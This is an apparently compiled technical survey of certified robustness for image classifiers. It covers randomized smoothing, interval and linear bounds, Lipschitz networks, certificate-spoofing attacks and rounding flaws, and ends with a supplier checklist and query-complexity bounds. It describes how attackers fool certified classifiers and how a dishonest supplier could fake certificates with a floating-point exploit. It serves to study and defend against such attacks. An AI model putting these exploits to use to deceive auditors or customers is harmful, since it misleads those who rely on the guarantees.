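where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x + σε instead. Multiplying this by √ᾱ_t gives exactly x_t, provided that σ equals √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, the matching step has ᾱ_t = 0.8, so the noisy image is multiplied by 0.894.

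The diffusion model then predicts the noise, and subtracting this prediction ε̂ gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} = x + \sigma(\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon).$$

Generating a picture with a diffusion model normally takes many small denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues denoise in a single step, because using many would require running a large network many times for every noisy copy and would let errors build up.

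On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a diffusion model to denoise images before passing them to an off-the-shelf classifier. This gave 62% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 54% at radius 1.0, compared with 49% and 37% for the 2019 method. Training the classifier further on denoised images raised these figures to 68% and 59%. On CIFAR-10, the benefit depends heavily on the classifier. An off-the-shelf 110-layer network reached 45.2% at radius 0.5, little better than the 2019 method. A vision transformer with 87 million parameters reached 57.0% in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025).

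The method is limited because the classifier receives increasingly distorted images as σ rises. The last formula shows that the denoised image differs from the original by σ times the error in the predicted noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues confirmed the growing distortion on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then trained the classifier on the worst distortions, which they generated by adjusting a random noise sample to increase the classifier's error after denoising, usually with a single gradient step. This takes far less computation than retraining the diffusion model. On ImageNet, their method raised certified accuracy from 59% to 64% at radius 1.0, and from 22% to 29% at radius 3.0.

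### Noise that varies with the input

No single σ suits every input. An image that the classifier recognises easily could tolerate heavy noise and get a large radius, but the same noise would make the vote unreliable on a harder image. Trying several values of σ on each input and keeping the one that gives the largest radius does not produce a valid certificate.

For example, suppose an input is one number, and f returns class B between −0.5 and 0.5 and class A elsewhere. The system uses σ = 0.25 for inputs up to 0.05 and σ = 1 for inputs above that. At x = 0, 95.4% of noisy copies get class B, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.42. At x = 0.1, only 38% of noisy copies get class B, so the system answers A. A perturbation of 0.1 has changed the answer, even though it is well within the certified radius. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it compares the votes at two points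 under the same noise, and here the noise differs between the two points.

Allowing σ to change only slowly helps very little for images. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an ℓ2 norm of about 97.0, with a standard deviation of only about 0.18. Raising σ to 0.251 increases the typical norm by 0.39, which is more than two standard deviations. A worst-case base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels and give a different output for each. Sun and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Súkeník and colleagues that, for this reason, Neyman-Pearson-type proofs permit only very limited variation in σ. Other researchers kept σ constant within a ball around each input they had already processed. Their systems had to store those balls, so a prediction could depend on earlier inputs.

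Sun and colleagues instead prove that σ is constant near the input. If σ keeps the same value at every point within distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary formula at that value gives radius R_c, then the answer cannot change within

$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

The proof is that every point inside this radius uses the same σ, so the ordinary theorem applies. A second smoothed classifier selects the noise level. Its classes are the permitted levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and its own noise level is fixed. Running CERTIFY on this selector gives R_σ, and running it on the image classifier at the selected noise level gives R_c. Each run may fail with probability α/2, which keeps the total failure probability at α. At 10,000 samples, the stricter confidence level lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

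Each training image is first certified at every permitted noise level, using only 100 samples. The selector learns from all the resulting radii instead of just the best noise level, because a wrong choice matters much more for some images than for others. The image classifier is then trained further at the noise levels the selector chooses.

The headline results are relative gains over Multiscale, an earlier system that also varies the noise. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 39.2% to 45.3%, a relative gain of 15.6%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 41.0% to 48.0%. The comparison with fixed noise is less favourable. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at each ℓ2 radius.

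| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Selected from 0.5 and 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Fixed noise at σ = 0.5 does better than the selector at every radius up to 1.5, even though the classifier in those tests had no further training. The selector's advantage is that it keeps most of this accuracy and still certifies some images at radius 2.0, all with one system. An operator who knows the required radius would do better to choose one σ for it. The selector also takes about 60% longer to run. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples, it took 22.6 seconds to certify each image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

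### Discarding uncertain votes

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that raising the vote share by ignoring noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure can also invalidate the radius. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest get class A, the reported share is 0.9, but the probability that a copy is both kept and assigned to class A is only 0.09. The smoothing theorem limits how fast this joint probability can change, but not how fast the share among the kept copies can change, because a perturbation also changes how many copies the system keeps.

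Their counterexample uses a single number as input and noise with σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if it lies below −1, where f returns class A, or above 1, where f returns class B. At x = −0.1, class A gets 57.6% of the kept votes, and the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.19. That radius is too large because, by symmetry, the answer changes at x = 0, which is 0.1 away.

The correction leaves the discarded copies in the total. Class A then has probability 18.4% and class B has 13.6%, and the full two-class formula gives (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136))/2 = 0.1, which is exactly right. This requires no extra runs of the network. The uncorrected formula remains valid if the region the filter keeps is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The regions kept by filters based on a network's confidence are generally not convex. Khilji and colleagues tested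 a published confidence filter and found inputs whose labels changed inside the radii computed from kept votes alone.

### The highest recent accuracies with smoothing

Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their 2025 results as the state of the art on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.75 and 1.0. Sun and colleagues published three months later and report no higher figure on ImageNet at any radius both papers cover. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for the 2025 method under the ℓ2 norm. The final column gives the 2019 figures of Cohen and colleagues, using the best σ for each radius.

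| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10, 2025 | ImageNet, 2025 | ImageNet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.6 | | |
| 0.5 | 62.8 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.75 | 54.6 | | |
| 1.0 | 46.6 | 64 | 37 |
| 2.0 | | 40 | 19 |
| 3.0 | | 29 | 12 |

The 2019 method of adversarially training the smoothed classifier is still ahead at the two smallest radii on CIFAR-10, with 74.9% and 63.4%. The 2025 ImageNet figures come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of about five percentage points. The improvement since 2019 is far larger than that, but the gain over the previous diffusion method at radius 1.0 is only five points. The tests used 10,000 samples per image, so with σ = 1.0 an image needs at least 9,997 agreeing votes to be certified at radius 3.0. More samples might raise the figure at that radius.

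The table leaves out the results of Lin and colleagues, which rest on an approximation of the network's votes.

### Why an ℓ2 radius gives little protection to each pixel

An ℓ2 certificate also implies an ℓ∞ certificate, but usually a very small one. If each of an input's d numbers changes by ε, the perturbation has ℓ2 size ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 and √d = 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 then covers changes of up to 1/388 to every pixel value, or 0.66/255, which is less than one step on the scale of 0 to 255.

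The same ℓ2 radius covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 4.6/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, because it has only 3,072 values. Covering the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on the larger image would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, four times the largest radius in the table above.

In 2020, separate papers by Blum and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues showed that no choice of noise, including noise designed for the ℓ∞ norm, avoids the problem with this conversion if the certificate uses only the vote shares and must hold for every base classifier. Blum and colleagues proved that the standard deviation of the noise on nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to ε√d.

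The reason is easiest to see with Gaussian noise. Suppose an attacker raises some pixels by ε and lowers the rest by ε. A base classifier could flip the signs of the lowered pixels and average all d values. The perturbation moves this average by ε, but independent noise mostly cancels out, moving it by only about σ/√d. The classifier can therefore detect the perturbation unless σ is comparable to ε√d. Certifying ε = 8/255 on the larger image requires σ = 3.9 even with a vote share of 99.9%. This is nearly four times the difference between black and white, and would hide almost all of the picture.

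A real network is unlikely to behave like this worst-case classifier, so extra information about it can yield a larger certificate. Li and colleagues get this information by measuring votes under a second noise distribution. They assume that f makes no errors on the noise samples closest to the input, which make up a fixed fraction of all samples. With a suitable type of noise, they prove that the ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ regardless of the image's size, or about 2.5/255 at σ = 0.5.

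Sampling cannot establish that f makes no errors in a region, though Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy this assumption for a significant portion of inputs. They need the assumption only to prove that the radius will grow. Their certificates are valid without it, because they calculate each one from measured votes.

### Interval bounds

Methods that follow the calculation inside the network can handle an ℓ∞ limit directly. The simplest, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each input can take, then calculates a range for each neuron's value, one layer at a time.

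Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

ReLU, the most common operation in such networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Suppose the network returns class A when y is positive. At the input (1, 0), y is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network returns A.

If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so y is at least 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.2. This bound is positive, so the answer is certified. The true minimum of y is 0.3.

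With changes of up to 0.2, both neurons lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and the bound is 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.4 = −0.1. Certification fails, although the true minimum is 0.1 and no attack exists. The bound combines the lowest value of the first neuron, which requires x₁ = 0.8, with the highest value of the second, which requires x₁ = 1.2, so no single input can produce both. In a deep network, errors like this build up at every layer.

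Interval bounds take only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, but they are useful mainly when developers have trained the network to keep them tight.

### Linear relaxations and branch and bound

A linear relaxation avoids this error by recording how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the example with changes of up to 0.2, both neurons stay above zero, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output simplifies to

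$$y = (x_1 - x_2) - 0.5(x_1 + x_2) = 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2.$$

Its minimum is 0.5 × 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is exact. For this network and input, interval bounds certify ℓ∞ radii up to 0.17, while the linear method certifies radii up to the true limit of 0.25.

The method becomes approximate when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. If the input can be anywhere between −1 and 1, for example, no single straight line describes the output, so the method encloses it between two lines. The upper line rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 1 at an input of 1, so it gives 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. Each ReLU whose input could have either sign adds some slack of this kind.

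If the bound is still too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases, a procedure known as branch and bound. In the interval example, the bound of −0.1 covered all values of x₁ from 0.8 to 1.2. Splitting this range at 1.0 gives a bound of 0.1 for the upper half and exactly 0 for the lower half. Only a positive bound settles a case, so the lower half must be split again. Splitting it at 0.9 gives bounds of 0.05 and 0.1. All three pieces now have positive bounds, so the proof is complete.

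An image has too many pixels to divide in this way. Verifiers for large networks usually split on an undecided ReLU instead, treating "positive" and "negative" as separate cases because ReLU is exactly linear in each. But k undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, and k may be in the thousands. Brau and colleagues report that even the faster methods, which stop at the relaxation, are too slow for systems that must respond in near real time.

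Verification also does not make a network more robust. If an adversarial example exists within the radius, an exact verifier can at most find it.

### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

The limit L on how fast a network's class scores can change is called a Lipschitz constant, and it is used to convert the gap between those scores into a certified radius. A small enough value is hard to find for an ordinary network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network, so ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if no input comes near this in practice.

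In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) build networks from blocks with a constant of 2, and state that any stack of these blocks also has a constant of at most 2. This does not follow from the multiplication rule. Certified radii based on this bound would need a separate proof that it holds for the whole stack.

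The usual solution is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the whole network also has a constant of 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. Designers favour orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. A matrix can have a constant of 1 and still shrink some directions, but this could reduce the gap between class scores without improving the bound.

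The bound is tight for the two-neuron network. Its first matrix stretches every vector by √2, so it is an orthogonal matrix times a constant. The second stretches vectors by at most √1.25. Their product is 1.58, so with a single output y = 0.5, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5/1.58 = 0.316. This is exactly the distance from (1, 0) to the nearest point where the class changes.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep matrices orthogonal during training. The first adds a penalty that pushes them towards orthogonality, but they only come close, so the constant is no longer exactly 1. The second stores unrestricted numbers and uses a formula to convert them into an orthogonal matrix, which guarantees the constant but adds computation to every training step. The third changes the training update so that an orthogonal matrix stays orthogonal.

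Training must also produce large gaps between class scores. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 1 requires a gap of at least √2, or about 1.41. A network trained only for accuracy may have valid certificates with radii close to zero. Developers therefore use a training objective that penalises gaps below the required size.

### A Lipschitz network with two billion parameters

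Until recently, most networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters, and adding more brought little benefit. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters. It uses the third training method and relies on the small steps in which large networks learn. For a small step, a few terms of a series approximate the computationally demanding part of the orthogonal update well, so each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Small errors still accumulate, so the procedure replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

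They also had to replace convolutions, which image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it simply shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network has 22.4% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison. A version trained for the much smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) reaches 41.2%. Smoothing still does much better, with 64% at radius 1. One likely reason is that smoothing can reuse large pretrained classifiers and diffusion models, whereas a Lipschitz network has to learn everything under its constraint.

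The contest is closer on CIFAR-10. A 512-million-parameter version, trained with additional artificial images, classifies 92.7% of unperturbed images correctly and has these certified accuracies:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 68.6% |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% |

At radius 0.14, this certified accuracy is higher than the 75.2% that the 2025 smoothing method achieves with no perturbation. At radius 0.42, smoothing is ahead, since it certifies 62.8% even at the larger radius of 0.5. The artificial images matter because, without them, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

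The certificates are still for the ℓ2 norm, so converting them to ℓ∞ involves the same division by √d. The approach also does not suit transformers, the design behind most current language models and many image models. Their attention layers multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input, so the output can change arbitrarily fast as the input grows. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing avoids this problem because it does not depend on the network's internal structure.

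Lipschitz networks are attractive mainly because they can certify an image in a single run, whereas smoothing takes about 100,000 runs at the 2019 settings.

The table compares the methods. "Probabilistic" means that each certificate has a small, chosen chance of being wrong.

| Method | Norm | Model size reached | Cost per input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, network trained on noise | ℓ2 | 50-layer network on ImageNet | About 100,000 runs; 110 seconds on ImageNet in 2019 | Probabilistic |
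| Smoothing with a diffusion model | ℓ2 | 552-million-parameter denoiser and 305-million-parameter classifier | About 10,000 runs of both networks; 14 seconds on CIFAR-10 with smaller networks | Probabilistic |
| Smoothing with selected noise | ℓ2 | The same two networks and a 50-layer selector | About 60% more than with fixed noise | Probabilistic |
| Interval bounds | Mainly ℓ∞ | Limited by loose bounds more than by computation | About two runs | Certain |
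| Linear relaxation with branch and bound | Mainly ℓ∞ | About 100,000 neurons for exact answers | Can double with each undecided ReLU | Certain, if the search finishes |
| Lipschitz network | Mainly ℓ2 | Two billion parameters | One run | Certain |

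## Checking what a certificate covers

Suppose a supplier claims that its image classifier has 64% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0. Even if the theorem behind that figure is sound, the customer may get much less protection than expected. The supplier may have deployed a different classifier from the one it certified, miscounted the votes, or certified robustness to changes that no real attacker would make.

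### The certified classifier and the deployed one

If the supplier certifies the smoothed classifier g but deploys the base classifier f alone to save computing time, the certificate gives no protection, even for the unaltered image. Suppose f returns class B for any image whose pixel values are all multiples of 1/255, and class A for everything else. Every ordinary image file meets that condition, so f returns B for all of them. Noisy copies almost never meet it, so f returns A for those, and CERTIFY returns class A with the largest radius it can.

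Real networks are less extreme, but Cohen and colleagues point out that when an image has many pixels, adding Gaussian noise almost never produces an image close to the original. Clean and noisy images are practically separate groups, and the votes come only from the noisy group.

A customer can detect the substitution by asking how many times the system runs its network per answer. A smoothed classifier needs many runs, so a single run means the system is using the base classifier f, unless the supplier uses another method such as a Lipschitz network. The supplier can fix this by deploying the smoothed classifier g, which takes about 100 runs per answer with PREDICT.

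### Valid certificates for wrong answers

Since a certificate does not show that the answer is right, an attacker can move an image well beyond its certified radius, into a region where g consistently gives the wrong class. The altered image then gets a large certificate of its own, which researchers call certificate spoofing.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) introduced the attack in *Breaking certified defenses*. It penalises uneven patterns and changes of colour rather than limiting the perturbation's norm. The resulting perturbations smoothly lighten and darken the image, and are large in norm but hard to notice. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On ImageNet at the same noise level, attacked images had smaller radii than natural ones (0.38 compared with 0.61), although the attack tried only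 ten wrong classes per image.

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) achieved the same effect with smaller perturbations. The attack confines the perturbation to the parts of the image that most influence the network, with edges that follow the outlines of objects. The attacker has full access to the model. The experiments used ℓ2 limits from 2 to 10 and 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each combination of model and noise level.

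Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25, the attack succeeded on nearly all images, while the 2020 attack reached about 40%. When the attacker needed a particular wrong label, the new attack succeeded on over 80% of images and the 2020 attack on just over 20%. A diffusion denoiser followed by a large transformer was the strongest defence, but the attack still succeeded on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the settings. In one case, a perturbation of size 4 turned an image with a certified radius of 0.40 into a misclassified one with a radius of 1.23. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that perturbation would change each value by only 2.6/255.

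In a user study, participants judged the new attack's images more natural than the 2020 attack's in 58% to 74% of comparisons. The study compared the two attacks' images with each other, not with the originals, so it does not show that people would overlook the changes.

Vo and colleagues state that "the attack does not invalidate the certificates produced". The certificates also still force the attacker to move the image a minimum distance. In the example, g gives the correct class everywhere within 0.40 of the original and the wrong class everywhere within 1.23 of the altered image. Those two balls cannot overlap, so the attacker had to move the image by at least 1.63. The attack is dangerous for systems that treat a large radius as evidence that the label is right. Certified accuracy leaves out the radii of misclassified test images, so a customer should ask for them.

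### Errors in the statistics

Suppose two classes each have exactly half of the true vote, so no positive radius is valid. If a supplier uses one set of noisy copies to choose the class and another to estimate its vote share, the chance of a false certificate is at most α. Using the same copies for both steps raises this limit to 2α, because either class may lead by chance.

Running CERTIFY repeatedly on one image and reporting only the largest radius increases the chance that the reported radius is false. If α is 0.001, that chance can reach 9.5% after 100 runs. The supplier can avoid this by making every choice before drawing fresh samples for the final estimate.

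A published accuracy curve may also combine several classifiers by using the best noise level at each radius. Every point may be correct, but no single classifier achieves the whole curve. In the 2019 ImageNet results, the classifier with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 had 0% at radius 1.0.

The error rate α applies to each certificate separately. If a supplier certifies 500 images with α = 0.001, the chance that at least one certificate is false can reach 39%. Using α/500 for each image gives a 99.9% chance that all 500 are valid. At 100,000 samples, this correction only lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.65σ. Cohen and colleagues reasonably left their results uncorrected because the effect on average accuracy was negligible, but a customer who relies on every certificate in a list needs the correction.

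The votes must also be independent of earlier inputs. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a base classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and the other class afterwards, so it would receive perfect certificates and then change its answer. A query log that influences f's answers would violate the same condition.

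Voráček and Hein also note that a supplier can draw one set of noise samples and reuse it for every test image. Each certificate keeps the same error rate, but the failures are no longer independent. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that all 500 certificates are false at once. Reuse is riskier in a deployed system, because an attacker who learned the noise could search for an input on which those samples give the wrong vote.

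### Guarantees that hold only on average

Smoothing limits the chance of error for each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a certificate that takes less compute but limits the chance of error only on average over inputs, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee.

The method first runs ordinary smoothing on a calibration set of a few hundred unlabelled images. It then sets a threshold for a test that takes much less computation. This test adds noise to an image once and approves the image if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds the threshold. The threshold must be high enough that the test rarely approves calibration images that smoothing could not certify.

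The permitted approval rate for those images is lower than the target error rate α, because an attacker can raise it. By the same bound as in the smoothing theorem, a perturbation of size r can raise a rate of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

to at most α. With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the permitted rate is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. The calibration formula counts the next, unseen image as one possible failure, so 500 images cannot establish a rate below 1/501, or 0.2%. With a calibration set of that size, the basic method therefore cannot approve anything at radius 0.75.

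On ImageNet at radius 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images, using 2,000 network runs per image. The shorter test approved 56.1%, using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the class. About 2.3% of all images passed the shorter test even though smoothing could not certify them. At radius 0.5, the shorter test approved 29.0% of images, while smoothing certified 54.7%.

A test can have a low average error rate and still fail on every attacked input of one kind. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 images show road signs, and the lightweight test wrongly approves every attacked road sign but makes no other mistakes. The table compares this case with a guarantee for each input at the same 5% level.

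| Chance of a false approval | Road signs | Other images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal guarantee, in this example | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Guarantee for each input | At most 5% | At most 5% | At most 5% |

Both satisfy a 5% limit on average, but an attacker who can choose the image will choose a road sign. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold for individual inputs, individual classes or shifted data, and that it assumes the attacker does not control which clean images arrive. They recommend it where a limited number of errors is acceptable, such as auditing large datasets.

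They also suggest running full smoothing on images that the quick test rejects. This raises the certified share to 72.4% and takes 829 runs per image on average. It does not remove the false approvals, because images that pass the quick test never reach the full procedure. A customer who sees a calibration set mentioned, or an α of several per cent, should ask what the guarantee averages over.

### Rounding errors

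The smoothing proof treats pixel values and noise as real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds noise of 0.00123 to a pixel value of 0.824 and stores 0.825. Subtracting 0.824 and adding it back gives 0.825 again. If the computer adds the same noise to a pixel value of 0, it stores 0.00123. Subtracting 0.824 then gives −0.823, and adding it back gives 0.001 instead of 0.00123. A base classifier can use this test to work out which pixel value the noise was added to.

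Voráček and Hein built such a classifier in a few lines of code, using a pixel value of 0.82 and σ = 0.5. All noisy copies of 0.82 passed the test, which gave a certified radius of 1.26 with a simple confidence bound and 1.9 with Clopper-Pearson. But only 46% of noisy copies of 0 passed, so the smoothed answer changes at a distance of 0.82, which is inside both certified radii.

The effect is stronger for whole images, because each pixel provides another clue. Voráček and Hein built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, grouped into two classes, although each of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test images could combine this classifier with an ordinary network and pass an inspection.

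They found no such problem in the ordinary networks they tested, but they still recommend a repair because it adds so little computation. The repair rounds each noisy pixel to a multiple of 1/255 and treats this rounding as part of f. Each noisy pixel then has finitely many possible values, so a program can calculate their probabilities precisely and sample them using random integers. On CIFAR-10, the repair raised the time per image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds with reused noise, or to 31.7 seconds with fresh noise. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius fell to 0.6, which is valid.

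Rounding can also affect how the radius is calculated. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the reported radii of models that nobody had designed to produce false certificates. One leading verifier wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 attacked images of handwritten digits. Another, based on integer programming, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 for an ordinarily trained network.

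Those counts use ordinary computer arithmetic, which can slightly underestimate the size of a perturbation. For linear classifiers of handwritten digits, a strict measurement cut the highest success rate from 23% to 0.16%. Many of the violations are also tiny and would hardly matter to a customer who chose the radius as a rough allowance. But subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not restore the proof. Jin and colleagues report that they could construct a linear classifier with adversarial examples as far as 0.1 inside its reported radius.

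The proposed repair is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result and reports the lower limit for the radius. It reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers from about 50% to zero. It would not fix the one-pixel example, because that error comes from the noisy inputs, not the radius formula. A customer should ask how the supplier handled both sources of error, and whether the deployed system uses the same number format as the certified one.

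### Forced abstention

Since an attacker can make PREDICT abstain inside the certified radius, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin. If PREDICT needs a vote share of q to answer reliably, that radius is

$$r = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

The table applies this to the earlier example, where σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p_A is 0.989 and the certified radius is 1.15. It assumes two classes and requires PREDICT to answer at least 99% of the time.

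| Samples used by PREDICT | Vote share needed | Radius with reliable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 59% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 1.11 |

A supplier that certifies with 100,000 samples but answers with 100 may be quoting a much larger radius than the one at which its system reliably responds.

Vo and colleagues observed many abstentions when their attack failed to produce its chosen label. A single smoothed network with σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of images when the attack had an ℓ2 limit of 2. That limit exceeds the largest radius certifiable with 100,000 samples at this noise level, so the result does not measure how often an attacker could force abstention inside a certified ball.

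If the system blocks inputs on which PREDICT abstains or sends them to a person, an attacker could still shut out legitimate users or overload the reviewers. However, a sudden rise in abstentions would be easy to notice, since PREDICT with 1,000 samples abstained on only 4% of ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25.

### Changes outside the ball

Many changes that preserve an image's meaning are far larger than any certified radius. The largest ImageNet radius in the earlier comparisons was 3. A 40 by 40 pixel sticker covers about 3% of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and if it changes each value it covers by 0.5, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 35. If an image of the same size shows a white line, one pixel wide and as tall as the image, on a black background, moving the line sideways by one pixel produces a perturbation of size 37. Rotation also moves edges, so even a slight turn can produce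 a large perturbation.

Ghiasi and colleagues note that other researchers have built attacks that rotate an image, shift it or change its colours. They show one image that a classifier gets wrong after one of these attacks removes all its colour.

Text has a similar problem. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified a smoothed language model that sorts news articles into four topics, measuring the radius in edits to tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads. Certified accuracy fell from 84.7% for one edit to 60.3% for three and 14.5% for five. Rewording a single sentence can easily take more than five edits. But inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a certificate for a sentiment classifier could guarantee the wrong answer for the edited sentence.

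A norm is only one way to define the permitted changes. Voráček and Hein cite certificates based on perceptual measures and on Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far brightness has to move across an image. A supplier can also test whether a norm is suitable by making a sample of realistic alterations, measuring them in that norm, and reporting how many fall within the certified radius.

### A short checklist

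Before relying on a certificate, a customer can ask the supplier to:

- identify the exact classifier in use, including its noise level and the number of runs per answer
- report certified radii for wrong answers as well as correct ones
- show that the final estimate used fresh samples, and state whether α covers one input, a whole list or an average
- explain how the certificate accounts for rounding
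- give the radius within which the deployed system reliably answers, and its rule for abstentions
- compare the certified radius with the measured sizes of realistic changes

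## Proving that an attacker needs many queries

A model without a useful certificate may have adversarial examples close to most of its inputs. Its owner can still try to prove that finding them takes many queries. The proof must cover every search strategy, including those nobody has invented. Głuch and Urbanke define what the owner has to prove and derive lower bounds for a few simple learning algorithms. Their method needs very little information about the model, but it guarantees only a small number of queries.

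### The definition of query complexity

The definition applies to a training procedure rather than a single trained classifier. The owner draws a training set at random and trains a classifier f on it. The attacker queries f for the class of q inputs, and may choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. The attacker must then commit, without further queries, to a rule p that maps every possible input x to an altered version p(x) within ℓ2 distance ε of x.

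The attack's error rate is the share of inputs for which f gives the wrong class at p(x). A white-box attacker achieves the highest possible rate. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries q with which some attacker reaches at least half of that rate, with probability at least 99% over the random training set. For example, if a white-box attacker can cause errors on 60% of inputs, the query-bounded attacker must reach at least 30%.

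As before, the attacker has unlimited computing power and lacks only the training set and any random choices made in training. A more general definition allows any share in place of one half, and any probability 1 − κ in place of 99%.

Committing to one rule for all inputs resembles a common real attack, in which the attacker queries a model, trains a copy on the answers and uses the copy to compute perturbations. It is unlike an attack in which the attacker spends every query on getting one file past a filter.

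### The counting argument

Suppose each answer is yes or no. The attacker's strategy is then a tree in which the first answer determines the second query, the first two answers determine the third, and so on. After q answers, the attacker has reached one of at most 2^q end points, each with its own rule p. Any strategy can therefore only choose among at most 2^q rules fixed in advance.

Let P be the highest probability, over the random training, with which any single fixed rule succeeds. The attacker succeeds only if the rule at the end point they reach succeeds, so adding up the probabilities for all the end points gives

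$$1-\kappa \ \le\ \Pr[\text{the attack succeeds}] \ \le\ 2^q P, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad q \ \ge\ \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{P}.$$

This is Głuch and Urbanke's main theorem. To use it, the owner only has to show that no fixed rule works against many of the classifiers that training might produce. In their proof, this condition is that the decision boundary has high entropy, meaning its exact position is hard to predict.

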